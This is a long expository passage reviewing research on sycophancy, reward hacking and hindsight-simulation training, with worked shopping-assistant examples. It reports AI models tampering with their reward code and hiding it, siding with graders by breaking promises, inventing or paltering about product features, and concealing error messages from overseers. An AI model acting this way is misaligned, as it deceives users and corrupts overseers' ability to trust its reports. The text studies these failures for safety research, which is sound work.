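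Both two-turn settings are also relevant to hindsight feedback. A couple who rated the booking assistant after arriving at the restaurant would know that they had no table. Liang and colleagues hope to discourage this kind of deception by simulating outcomes. The transplant patient, however, already gives the second rating after acting on the advice, and the rating is still good. The simulated outcome includes the pleasant hours after the missed dose but ends before any harm to the organ could show. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for harmful actions to lead consistently to better ratings. Still, a rating based on an outcome is useful only if the outcome extends far enough to include the harm.

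### From sycophancy to reward tampering

Rewarding sycophancy might also make a model more willing to exploit its training in other ways. Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in an experiment summarised in *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model in a series of environments that each gave it a chance to cheat. The first rewarded it for echoing a user's political views. A later one let it alter a checklist so that unfinished tasks appeared complete. Finally, the researchers gave the model access to a version of its own training code, including the part that calculated its reward. They had not trained it in that situation.

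The model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about 0.14%, and in seven of those it also hid what it had done. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials. At the first model's rate, it would have done so about 137 times, so the difference is not due to chance.

Training the model out of its sycophancy reduced tampering substantially but didn't eliminate it. This suggests that the sycophancy contributed to the tampering, and that correcting a visible fault can leave some of its effects behind. Adding standard harmlessness training made no significant difference.

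The model that tampered had been through the whole series, including environments that rewarded much more blatant cheating than political flattery, so the experiment doesn't show that sycophancy alone leads to tampering. Sycophancy by itself carried over to the next stage, the checklist. The researchers had also told the model that it was in training and given it a hidden scratchpad for planning. Anthropic did not claim that the models it was then selling would tamper in realistic use.

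### Siding with the grader

A model can learn flattery as a habit, without representing how its replies are scored. It can also learn to work out what the scoring process rewards and produce it. If developers changed the scoring, the habit would last until further training removed it, but a model that tracked the scoring could change its behaviour as soon as it learned of the change.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies this tracking, which it calls reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever scores the output, whether a reward model, an automatic test or a monitor. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because the grader usually rewards what the developer wants. The team, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore gave models false beliefs in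 which what the grader rewards conflicts with what the developer wants.

They did so by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. For one copy, the documents describe a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python, and users who prefer explicit loops. For the other copy, the preferences are reversed. The documents never show a model acting on these preferences. The team then gives both copies ordinary coding tasks and calculates

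grader gap = P(comprehension | grader wants it, users don't) − P(comprehension | users want it, grader doesn't).

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The opposing preference is necessary because, in early trials, models that learned only one party's preference tended to attribute it to the others too.

As a check, the team measured two models that Redwood Research, a safety organisation, had trained to cheat on coding tests. On short Python tasks, the average gap rose from 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to 86 in its cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15. Another check gave a less clear result, as a model trained to please users still sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations. The team attributes this to the model's training, not to the measurement.

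The main model tested was OpenAI's o3, at four points in a capabilities-focused reinforcement learning run with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model sided more with the grader as training went on, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU law. This increase was clear on some evaluations and uncertain on others. The model's preferences among users, leadership and the law changed much less.

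Højmark and colleagues then tested honesty instead of coding style. The model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but can finish its task only by breaking the promise. Some documents describe a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who want honesty, while others swap these preferences.

| Point in training | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
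|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw the documents. Learning that the grader rewarded finishing the task therefore changed little, even though the same documents described leaders who demanded honesty. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty almost eliminated the broken promises. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern.

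This evidence comes from one training run, mostly on short programming tasks. It doesn't show that sycophancy causes reward-seeking, or that a chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings would also become reward-seeking. A model might track graders when it writes code but rely on simpler habits of pleasing people in conversation. If chatbots do become reward-seeking, a better rating method would improve their behaviour only where they expected it to apply, and hindsight feedback would give them a reason to produce whatever makes the simulated outcome look good.

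## How hindsight simulation works, with a shopping assistant as the example

Liang and colleagues designed reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation (RLHS) for conversations in which someone asks a chatbot for advice and then acts on it. In their main example, an online store, the assistant can read the product listings but the customer can't. The customer asks the assistant a question or two, decides whether to buy, and rates the service.

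### Why a rating is a prediction

Like the buyer of the walking boots, a customer who rates the assistant at the end of the chat is predicting how the purchase will turn out, mostly from what the assistant has just said. Liang and colleagues found that training on such ratings often leads the model to invent or exaggerate good features and leave out or play down bad ones, which they call "positive illusion".

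This diagnosis rests on their view that the value of advice comes from what people do after reading it and what happens to them as a result, so nobody can judge it from the text alone. A rosy description may be harmless if the customer would have bought the same thing anyway, but it does harm when it changes the purchase.

Overseers can also guess wrongly when nobody has misled them. In another example from the paper, a user asks for code that fits a polynomial to some data. One program's curve passes through every point, while another's misses a few. An overseer may well prefer the perfect fit without realising that it fits noise in the data and will predict new data badly. Testing both programs on new data before rating them would reveal the problem.

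### The television example

In one conversation from the paper, a customer needs a television with 8K, a very high screen resolution, and wants the cheapest one that has it. The store offers three sets. The experiments score the customer's choice by its true utility:

- Buying nothing scores 0.
- Buying a product without the required feature scores −1.
- Buying a product with the feature scores 1 if the customer has no preference about price. If price matters, the score is the price of the cheapest product with the feature divided by the price paid.

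The listing for set B gives no resolution, so the scores depend on whether B has 8K:

| Choice | Price | 8K in the listing | Utility if B lacks 8K | Utility if B has 8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,860 | Yes | 0.77 | 0.54 |
| B | $1,010 | Not specified | −1 | 1 |
| C | $1,438 | Yes | 1 | 0.70 |
| Nothing | – | – | 0 | 0 |

An assistant trained on immediate ratings correctly said that A and C have 8K. It then recommended B as the most affordable option and made up the claim that B had 8K too. It also told the customer that C supports HDR, a feature that improves contrast, although C was listed as not supporting it. The customer bought B. After training with hindsight, the same base model named C as the cheapest set with 8K, and the customer bought C.

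### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let s stand for the state of the world when the conversation ends, including facts the customer can't see, such as B's resolution. Let z stand for the customer's state of mind at that point. Counting steps from the end of the conversation, the customer's utility over the next N steps is

U = r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + … + γᴺ r(s_N, a_N).

Here r measures how good each step is for the customer, given the state of the world, the customer's action a and the customer's preferences. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. Liang and colleagues call this sum the hindsight value of a course of events, because someone looking back from the end could add it up.

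Nobody knows the course of events in advance, so they also define EU(s, z), the average of U over everything that might happen if the world starts in state s and the customer acts from state of mind z. The two kinds of feedback then aim at different averages:

foresight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the customer's belief b(s | z);

expected hindsight value = average of EU(s, z), with s drawn from the world model's belief P_W(s).

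The formulas differ only in whose belief about the world is used to weight the average. The customer's state of mind z appears inside EU in both, because a false belief affects the customer's choice no matter who evaluates it. In the foresight value, z also sets the probabilities of the states of the world. A false claim therefore affects foresight feedback by changing both what the customer buys and how well the customer expects the purchase to turn out. Hindsight feedback is meant to remove the second effect. The same reasoning applies to a separate overseer who reads the conversation and believes the claim.

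Suppose the assistant honestly says that B's resolution is unknown, and the customer thinks there is a 20% chance that B has 8K. Buying C has an expected utility of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.94, and buying B has an expected utility of 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−1) = −0.6, so the customer buys C and the foresight value is 0.94. If the assistant instead claims that B has 8K and the customer fully believes it, the customer buys B and expects a utility of 1, so the false claim gets a higher immediate rating than the honest answer.

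Now suppose the average uses a world model's probabilities, and the world model also gives B a 20% chance of having 8K. The honest reply still scores 0.94. The customer who heard the false claim still buys B, but that purchase now scores −0.6. If the simulated outcome is that B lacks 8K, the honest reply scores 1 and the false one scores −1.

The false claim scored only 0.06 higher under foresight because the honest assistant had a good television to offer. If none of the three sets had 8K, an honest reply would lead to no purchase and score 0, while a false claim that the customer believed would still score 1 under foresight. An assistant trained on immediate ratings therefore has the most to gain from lying when the store has nothing suitable. In another conversation reported by Liang and colleagues, a model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K when neither did.

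### From conversations to training

RLHS turns the idea into training data in five stages:

1. The assistant answers the customer's question, with the full listings in its prompt.
2. A simulated customer decides what to do. A language model reasons in writing and then chooses between buying A, B or C and buying nothing.
3. A world model produces the outcome, for example that the television the customer bought does not have 8K.
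4. The overseer compares two such conversations, with their purchases and outcomes, and picks the store that gave the better service.
5. A training algorithm uses these preferences to update the assistant.

The overseer compares two stores because real customers tend to judge a service against others they have used. Llama-3.1-70B, a large open model, plays the customer and the overseer in the experiments, and in the main version it is also the world model. It supplied 10,000 training comparisons and 1,000 validation comparisons for each of the two smaller models that served as assistants. In the baseline, which trains on immediate feedback, the overseer gives its preference before the customer learns the outcome.

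The fifth stage can use either of two standard algorithms, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or direct preference optimisation (DPO). PPO moves the policy in small steps towards replies that a reward model scores highly. DPO directly makes the preferred replies more likely relative to the rejected ones, so it needs no separate reward model.

The simulated store sells ten kinds of product, each with a price and eight features. For each feature, the listing either describes a good version, describes a poor one, or leaves it unspecified, so a television, for example, has 3⁸ = 6,561 possible descriptions, not counting its price. The final version of the paper, by Liang and colleagues, adds restaurant recommendations and advice on online courses.

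The method depends on keeping the assistant's reply out of the world model's prompt. If the prompt included the conversation, the world model might treat the claim that B has 8K as true and simulate a delighted owner. Liang and colleagues suggest including only the purchase and the facts about the products. In the formula above, the world model's belief therefore does not depend on z, whereas the customer's does.

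### Partial and oracle hindsight

With partial hindsight, the overseer learns only some of what happened, as a real customer would. Someone who buys B finds out that it lacks 8K. Someone who buys C finds out that it has 8K but doesn't learn whether another set would have been cheaper. With oracle hindsight, the overseer gets all the information about the products.

A conversation about dishwashers shows why the difference matters. The customer wanted adjustable racks at the lowest price. Dishwasher A had them for $950 and B for $770. C cost $584, but its listing did not specify whether its racks were adjustable. An assistant trained with partial hindsight told the customer that A was the only suitable option. The customer bought A, which has a true utility of 770/950, or about 0.81, compared with 1 for B.

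Partial hindsight would not expose that mistake. The customer would find that A has adjustable racks, as promised, and would have no reason to suspect that B was a better buy. Oracle hindsight would show both the racks and B's price. Liang and colleagues present this conversation as a failure case and acknowledge that partial hindsight may still encourage an assistant to conceal or misstate prices.

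A customer who buys nothing may learn even less. In the paper's study with human participants, people who left without buying received no further information. If an assistant wrongly told them that the store had nothing suitable, they would miss the chance of a utility of 1 and never find out. Oracle hindsight could correct this too, but it requires the facts about every alternative. A simulated store has those facts in its database. An adviser on careers or medical treatment usually does not know how the other options would have turned out.

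### How far ahead the simulation must look

A simulation has to stop somewhere, so it can miss later consequences. Liang and colleagues give a limit on how much this can matter when comparing two policies. If the simulation covers N steps, the estimated difference in utility between the policies is within

γ^(N+1) × (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ)

of the true difference over an unlimited future. The formula adds up the missing steps. Each can change the difference by at most the range of the reward, r_max − r_min, and discounting makes each later step count for less.

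With γ = 0.9 and a reward range of 1, two policies can differ by at most 10. The error limit is 9 at N = 0, about 3.1 at N = 10 and about 0.05 at N = 50. The paper also converts the limit into a range for the overseer's choices, using the Bradley–Terry formula that relates scores to preferences. If one policy is truly better by 1, that corresponds to winning 73% of comparisons. With N = 50, the limit keeps the winning rate between about 72% and 74%. With N = 10, the rate could be anywhere from 11% to 98%, so the limit alone doesn't guarantee that the better policy wins.

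Part of the improvement at N = 50 comes from discounting. With γ = 0.9, a harm 50 steps away has about 0.5% of the weight of an immediate one. Someone who cares more about the distant future needs a much longer simulation. With γ = 0.99, reducing the limit to 0.05 takes around 760 steps.

The number of steps needed in practice depends on when the consequences arrive. A customer can see within a day that a television lacks 8K. For the transplant patient in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, a few more steps could make the estimate worse by adding pleasant hours before any damage shows. The actual error can therefore grow with N, even though the limit on it always shrinks.

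The calculation also leaves out the problem that motivated RLHS, which is that a persuasive assistant might give the overseer false expectations about the consequences. Liang and colleagues treat ordinary RLHF as the case N = 0, in which the overseer sees no consequences, but the formula only counts the missing steps. The case against foresight feedback therefore depends more on the definitions of the two values than on this bound. The bound also assumes that the simulated steps match what would really happen.

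### What happens when the world model is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that mistakes in the world model give the assistant nothing to manipulate, because they are "not dependent on the AI output". The argument is right about the mistakes themselves, but the customer's choice does depend on the reply. Let P(c | y) be the chance that the customer makes choice c after reply y, let Q(c) be that choice's true average utility, and let e(c) be the amount by which the world model overrates it. The reply's simulated score is then the sum, over all choices, of

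P(c | y) × [Q(c) + e(c)].

If the world model overrates every choice by the same amount, every reply's score rises equally, which doesn't affect training. Random errors that average out to zero are also harmless, given enough comparisons. But if the world model overrates one choice more than the others, the assistant can raise its score by steering customers towards that choice.

Suppose the world model overestimates how often products have features their listings omit, and gives B a 95% chance of having 8K. Buying B then scores 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90, and buying C scores 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.70 ≈ 0.72. Hindsight feedback would reward the false claim about B, and the assistant could learn to promise any feature a listing leaves out.

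The world model has to be badly wrong to produce this result, because B overtakes C only if the model gives B more than about an 87% chance of having 8K. At 50%, the model would still be quite inaccurate, but hindsight would favour the honest reply. If A and C also lacked 8K, though, the best alternative would be to buy nothing, and any chance above 50% would make B look better. Hindsight simulation can therefore work with a less accurate world model when one option is clearly best than when the choice is close.

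*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a general definition of this danger. Let J be a policy's average total reward in the real environment and J′ its average in the simulation. The world model is exploitable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) but J′(π′) > J′(π).

In the television example, π recommends C and π′ makes the false claim about B. The paper proves that on large enough sets of policies, essentially every world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies correctly or rates them all the same. For smaller, finite sets, it finds no general guarantee that a useful but imperfect world model will be safe.

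The theorem shows that such a pair exists, but the difference between the two policies may be tiny, and training may never come across them. Even so, we can't assume that inaccuracies never matter. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also derives a "safe horizon" within which a relaxed form of exploitation, which allows for a margin of error, cannot occur. This creates a tradeoff with the bound on missing steps, because a longer simulation leaves out fewer consequences but gives the world model more opportunities to go wrong.

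How much the assistant exploits errors in the simulator will depend on how hard training searches for them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) argues that powerful reinforcement learning inevitably exploits even minor inaccuracies in a simulator. The RLHS experiments put less pressure on the world model than that suggests, because the team collected the comparisons first and then trained the assistant on them. The assistant could pick up a bias of the world model only if that bias had affected those comparisons. A system that kept running new simulations as the assistant improved would give the assistant more chances to find such biases.

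Dann and colleagues propose training the simulator against an opponent that looks for policies whose results the simulator predicts badly. In experiments on continuous control, where a policy makes a stream of fine adjustments, this reduced prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the situations that mattered most. Policies trained entirely in simulation then performed nearly as well as the best real ones. For a shopping assistant, an equivalent might be to check whether real buyers return the products that the simulation rates highly.

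Liang and colleagues say that their theoretical result also holds when the assistant's own model simulates the outcomes. Such a simulation can penalise a claim that the model has information against, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes both as assistant and as simulator. If the model wrongly assumes that all expensive televisions have 8K, it may recommend one for that feature and then simulate a satisfied customer.

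### What the overseer still reads

The definition of expected hindsight value assumes that feedback depends on the outcome alone. In practice, the overseer also considers the conversation. If two assistants sell the customer the same television, the overseer can prefer the more flattering one. Hindsight feedback therefore discourages flattery that leads to a bad purchase, but may still reward flattery that doesn't change the purchase.

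An assistant might also influence how the overseer interprets the outcome. This would be hard with the television, because the simulated outcome shows clearly whether it has 8K. It would be easier with a business plan that fails after a year. The assistant could praise the plan but warn at the start that even excellent plans fail in a bad economy, and an overseer who remembered the warning might blame the economy. Farquhar and colleagues also object that feedback on outcomes can reward hacks spread over several steps.

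### Overseers who see only part of what happened

The year before RLHS, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, had analysed overseers who can't see everything an AI system does. An overseer might read an agent's log, for instance, without seeing every change the agent made to the computer. In their model, a sequence of events s produces an observation o, and the overseer forms a belief B(s | o) about what happened. If G(s) is the true total reward of the events, the overseer's feedback reflects

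G_obs(s) = average of G(s′), with s′ drawn from B(s′ | o).

Ordinary RLHF then trains the policy to maximise G_obs, which measures how good the events look to the overseer.

Their main example is an agent that installs a graphics driver and then CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on graphics chips. Installing the driver earns 1 point, and a failed CUDA installation costs 5, for a total of −4. The agent can hide the error message, in which case the log looks as if it never tried to install CUDA. Hiding a failure costs the user a further r points. Suppose the overseer sees such a log and suspects, with probability p, that the agent has hidden a failure. The overseer's estimate of the total is 1 − p(5 + r), which is better than −4 whenever

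p < 5 / (5 + r).

With r = 5, the agent gains from hiding errors if the overseer's suspicion is below 50%. At 40%, a hidden failure looks like −3 instead of −4, although its true value is −9.

Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, the agent installs the software package NumPy, and the log shows nothing if the installation succeeds. An overseer who doubts that the agent did the work will reward it for printing a long, detailed log as proof, which the user would prefer not to have. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and the hidden errors deceptive inflation.

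They prove that these are the only two ways to go wrong, provided that the same events always produce the same observation. Suppose the policy that looks best to the overseer is worse than the truly best policy, which looks worse to the overseer. Then the policy that looks best must have a larger difference between its apparent value and its true value (apparent minus true). This difference equals the average amount by which the overseer overrates a policy minus the average amount by which the overseer underrates it. So compared with the truly best policy, the policy that looks best must be overrated more, which is deceptive inflation, or underrated less, which is overjustification. The result also applies to DPO.

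Liang and colleagues argue that their problem differs from this one because the overseer in the earlier work fails to see what happened during the interaction, whereas their user fails to predict what will happen afterwards. As evidence that limited observation was not the main problem, they note that partial hindsight did almost as well as oracle hindsight in their tests. But partial hindsight reveals whether the purchased product has the required feature, the most important fact the customer couldn't see before, so its success is compatible with either explanation.

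The television example fits both descriptions, because B's resolution is a present fact that the customer can't observe and also something the customer will discover later. The definitions don't clearly separate the two either, because they treat all uncertainty about the future as uncertainty about the current state of the world. Foresight value and G_obs are both averages over a belief that may be wrong.

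The two settings differ more clearly in where the belief comes from. Lang and colleagues assume that what the overseer observes depends only on the state of the world. This leaves out cases in which the AI system tells the overseer how things went, such as an investment assistant that tells clients their savings are growing. In the store, the customer learns almost everything from the assistant and then spends money based on that information.

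Lang and colleagues propose a different remedy. They try to infer the overseer's values from the overseer's choices, using a known model of the overseer's beliefs. They tested this in four small simulations where ordinary RLHF had failed to find the best policy, and the corrected method found it in three, once by luck. Sometimes the choices don't contain enough information. For example, if a successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages, no number of comparisons will show whether the overseer would prefer them suppressed.

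Hindsight simulation gives the overseer more to observe, so it doesn't require a model of the overseer's beliefs. In the CUDA example, a simulated user could try to run a program and find that it doesn't work. But facts that remain hidden after the simulation can still distort the feedback, as with the cheaper dishwasher.

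## What the tests of hindsight simulation found

Liang and colleagues tested RLHS in the online store and in two similar services, which recommended restaurants and online courses. The assistants were two small open models from Meta, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Llama-3.1-70B played the other roles in the main runs. Each service had 11,000 preference pairs and a separate test set of 1,200 scenarios.

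Each test gives two scores. One is the simulated customer's rating of the service, which is given from 1 to 5 and then rescaled to run from −1 to 1. The other is the true utility of the customer's choice, which also runs from −1 to 1.

### Ratings and true utility in the simulated store

These are the store results for Llama-2-7B:

| Algorithm | Feedback | World model | Rating | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
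| PPO | Immediate | – | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.41 | +0.18 |
| PPO | Partial hindsight | The assistant's own model | 0.49 | +0.12 |
| DPO | Immediate | – | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO | Partial hindsight | Llama-3.1-70B | 0.35 | +0.18 |

With PPO and immediate feedback, ratings rose almost to the maximum during training, while average true utility fell to −0.71, lower than if the simulated customers had left the store without asking anything. An unsuitable purchase scores −1 and no other outcome scores below zero, so at least 71% of the customers must have bought a product that lacked the feature they needed.

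Partial hindsight turned that loss into a modest gain. If good, poor and unspecified features were equally likely in the listings and an unspecified feature counted as missing, about 70% of scenarios would contain a suitable product, and a perfect adviser would average about 0.70. By this rough estimate, an assistant that scores 0.18 still gives a lot of poor advice.

Immediate feedback did more damage with PPO than with DPO, and the difference was statistically significant. Unlike DPO, PPO keeps generating new replies during training, so it has more chances to find ones the reward model overrates. This is probably the effect Shapira and colleagues describe, in which harder optimisation enlarges a small flaw in the reward. Under partial hindsight, the two algorithms reached the same true utility.

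The run in which Llama-2-7B simulated its own outcomes tests the claim that RLHS doesn't need an accurate world model. True utility fell only from 0.18 to 0.12, a small drop given that the paper reports an uncertainty of about 0.03 to 0.04 for each figure. But the store setting makes this test fairly easy, because the main thing to simulate is whether the purchased product has a certain feature, and the listing often includes that information. A world model for medical or career advice would have to predict consequences that nobody has written down.

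The restaurant and course services, tested with Llama-3-8B, showed the same pattern. Training on immediate feedback increased satisfaction and reduced true utility, while training with hindsight raised true utility substantially. Both services are built much like the store, offering three options with a price and eight features, and the customer needs one of those features. So the result isn't specific to televisions and dishwashers, but these tests don't cover other kinds of advice.

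### The study with human shoppers

Liang and colleagues then tested with people two versions of Llama-3-8B that they had trained with DPO, one on immediate feedback and the other with partial hindsight. The 200 participants, recruited in the United States through the survey platform Prolific, each shopped in one of ten scenarios drawn at random from the test set. Ten people used each assistant in each scenario.

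A participant received a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and a list of products whose features were hidden. The participant could ask about the feature or the price, or decide whether to buy. After deciding, the participant rated the assistant. Buyers then learned whether their product met the requirement, and everyone rated the assistant again. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep the product or return it. The regret rate is the share who returned it.

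| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained with partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People who used the first assistant were much less satisfied once they knew what they had bought, while satisfaction with the second hardly changed. Immediate ratings of the second assistant also correlated with true utility, but those of the first showed no significant correlation. This is good evidence that customers can't reliably detect bad advice at the end of a chat, and that hindsight training gave these ten groups of shoppers better advice.

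The study is weaker evidence that human ratings would have taught the assistant to mislead people. The immediate ratings differ by only 0.05 points, well within chance for about 100 people per assistant. If people rate honest and misleading assistants equally, their ratings neither discourage nor reward false claims. A slight preference could still matter under strong optimisation, and it might be larger in stores with nothing suitable to sell, where an honest answer would disappoint customers most. Still, the first assistant learned to make false claims from a simulated overseer, and simulated customers seem easier to impress than people. In the simulated tests, they gave mostly 5s to assistants trained on immediate feedback.

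The study's design also limits the result. The assistants' replies were written in advance, so the ten people in each group chose from the same few answers, but the significance tests treat these people as independent. The tiny p-values (about 4 in 100 million for true utility) show that the difference between these particular sets of replies is real. For predicting how the assistants would compare in new scenarios, the effective sample size is closer to the ten scenarios than to the 200 participants. The paper reports better results for hindsight consistently across the scenarios, which partly eases this concern.

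Because the replies were prepared, participants also couldn't argue or ask whether the assistant was sure. The study therefore couldn't show whether the assistant would give up a correct answer under pushback, which the experts surveyed by Ye and colleagues considered the most sycophantic behaviour. Participants didn't spend their own money or use a product. They learned the outcome from a message in a session that typically lasted about five minutes.

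### Do the simulated judgements match people's?

The training data came entirely from simulated customers and overseers, so Liang and colleagues compared the simulations with real people. They took ten scenarios from the training set and had 30 people work through each one, visiting two stores and choosing the one with the better service. Llama-3.1-70B matched the majority in all ten scenarios, and 95% of its actions, such as buying a product or leaving, were the same as the participants'.

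Ten scenarios are too few to establish near-perfect agreement. A simulated overseer that matched the majority three times in four would match it on all ten about 6% of the time. The majority vote also doesn't show how divided people were, since a 16–14 split counts the same as a unanimous vote. The check does make it unlikely that the simulated overseer's preferences in the store were wildly different from people's.

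In open conversation, simulated users can behave differently from real ones. *PRISM-X* (2026) compared real and simulated conversations with language models, scoring each turn for sycophancy. Among 505 real participants, sycophancy by the user predicted more sycophancy in the model's next reply, but with simulated users it predicted less. An experiment that relied on simulated users could therefore miss how people and models encourage each other's sycophancy. This mutual encouragement has little chance to develop in a store where the customer asks one or two factual questions.

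Measurements of sycophancy may depend less on the choice of simulator. *FIGS* (2026), a benchmark for sycophancy over several turns, swapped the language model that plays the user and found that each assistant's rate of sycophancy changed little. One assistant stayed between 38% and 42%, and another between 67% and 72%. But this test compared simulators only with each other, so they could all differ from people in the same way.

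### Benchmarks outside the store

Liang and colleagues also gave their store-trained Llama-3-8B assistants three general benchmarks, without any further training. On TruthfulQA, which asks questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods, the hindsight-trained assistant was more accurate than the one trained on immediate feedback. The other two benchmarks, TrustLLM and HaluEval, gave these results:

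| Test | Better score | Base model | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TrustLLM: sycophancy | Lower | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
| TrustLLM: hallucination, average accuracy | Higher | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM: refusal to reveal private data | Higher | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| HaluEval: question answering | Higher | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval: dialogue | Higher | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.62 |
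| HaluEval: summaries | Higher | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

The sycophancy test comes closest to the narrow definition of sycophancy, because it measures how much the model's answers shift when the user's stated preference changes. Hindsight training lowered the score by 0.018 from the base model, and immediate feedback raised it by 0.015. Both changes go in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small enough that the hindsight-trained assistant still changed its answers about as often as the base model did, and the paper gives no margin of error.

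Customers in the store ask factual questions and rarely state a false belief for the assistant to endorse, so the main experiments provide much better evidence about false product claims than about agreement with users' opinions and mistakes.

The gains on hallucination and privacy are larger but harder to explain. In HaluEval, the model judges whether a given answer contains invented information, so guessing gets about half the questions right, and none of these assistants does much better. In the privacy test, the hindsight-trained assistant refused more requests for people's email addresses. It may have learned in the store to admit when a feature was unspecified, and so become more cautious in general. More caution would help on both kinds of test without any better understanding of privacy. It could also lead to needless refusals, which these scores don't measure.

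### Why partial hindsight can reward saying less

In the dishwasher conversation, the assistant trained with partial hindsight recommended a $950 model without mentioning that a $770 one would also meet the customer's needs. The assistant trained on immediate feedback told the same customer that the $584 model had adjustable racks, which the listing did not specify, and the customer bought it. Omitting the $770 model was better than inventing a feature, but it still misled the customer, who spent $180 more than necessary and explained the choice by saying there was no information about the other two models.

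Since the simulated customer finds out only about the purchased product, the outcome always looks good if the assistant names one product that certainly meets the requirement. If it also mentions the cheaper ones, the customer may buy the product with the unspecified racks and regret it. The assistant can therefore score more reliably by recommending one safe product, whatever its price, and not mentioning the others.

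Comparing the stores could sometimes reveal the omission. In the paper's prompt for AI feedback, the two stores offer the same three products. If only one assistant mentions the $770 dishwasher, an attentive overseer could notice that the other assistant's customer overpaid. If both assistants omit it, the overseer has no evidence of the omission.

The customer in this example couldn't see the prices either. Liang and colleagues varied whether customers could see prices between scenarios, and a customer who saw a cheaper dishwasher would at least have known to ask about it. One conversation can't show how often the problem occurs, but it suggests that an evaluation of hindsight training should count omissions as well as false claims, particularly where the adviser knows the price and the customer doesn't.

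### What immediate feedback does to truthfulness

Six months after the first version of RLHS, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked more closely at the assistants they had trained on immediate feedback in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of "bullshit", speech produced without regard for whether it is true. This differs from lying, because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to avoid it.

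The team returned to the store and focused on the cheapest of the three products, where a false claim is most tempting. They made three versions of each of the 1,200 scenarios. In one, the product had the feature the customer wanted, in another it lacked it, and in the third the listing didn't specify. A language model then judged whether the assistant had claimed that the product had the feature. These are the results for Llama-3-8B:

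| What the assistant's listing showed | Claimed the feature before training | Claimed the feature after training |
|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Feature unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Feature absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

The three versions were equally common, so these rates can be used to calculate how often the listing supported a "yes". Before training, it did so about 73% of the time. After training on immediate feedback, the figure was only 39%, so a customer could learn little from hearing "yes". An assistant that always said yes would have reached 33%.

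The training could have confused the model about what the listings contained, or it could have left its knowledge intact and changed what it told customers. To separate the two, the paper introduces a Bullshit Index:

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|.

Here p is the probability the model gives to a statement in a multiple-choice question, y is 1 if the model tells the customer the statement is true and 0 if it says it is false, and r is the correlation between p and y. The index is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its beliefs and near 1 when they are unrelated to its beliefs. A consistent liar would also score near 0, because it claims the opposite of what it believes.

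Training raised the index by about 0.29. The team concludes that the model mostly still had the information in the listing, but that its statements reflected that information less. If so, the remedy should change the model's incentives rather than supply better information. The conclusion assumes that multiple-choice probabilities fairly measure a small model's beliefs.

Some of the misleading replies contained no false statements. *Machine Bullshit* uses "paltering" for literally true statements that mislead, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its high risk. Paltering became 57.8 percentage points more common in the store after training. A statistical model of customers' decisions associated it with a loss of 0.49 in true utility before training and 0.89 afterwards, more than for claims without evidence. An audit that only checked whether each sentence was true would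 therefore miss some of the worst advice.

The effects were much smaller outside the store. The four forms of bullshit the team counted rose by about 8 to 10 points on a new set of 2,400 scenarios with 100 kinds of assistant, and by about 4 to 10 points on political questions. The categories are also somewhat subjective. Human raters often disagreed about which replies fit them, although the AI judge matched the human majority in 70% to 90% of cases.

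In tests of several commercial and open models, asking the models to reason before answering consistently increased empty rhetoric and paltering. So a developer probably can't fix a bad training incentive just by having the model reason more.

*Machine Bullshit* makes the diagnosis behind RLHS more convincing, at least for these models. But it examines the assistants trained on immediate feedback, so it adds little evidence about whether hindsight fixes the problem. Running the same tests on the hindsight-trained assistants would show whether they mislead customers less overall or have shifted from false claims to paltering, as the dishwasher conversation might suggest.

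### Scoring replies by simulated later turns

Other groups have also started to reward replies for what happens later. Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, start from a different complaint, that assistants trained to look helpful in a single turn answer vague requests immediately when they should ask what the user wants. Their method continues the conversation with a simulated user and scores the result:

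reward for a reply = average of R(whole conversation), over simulated continuations.

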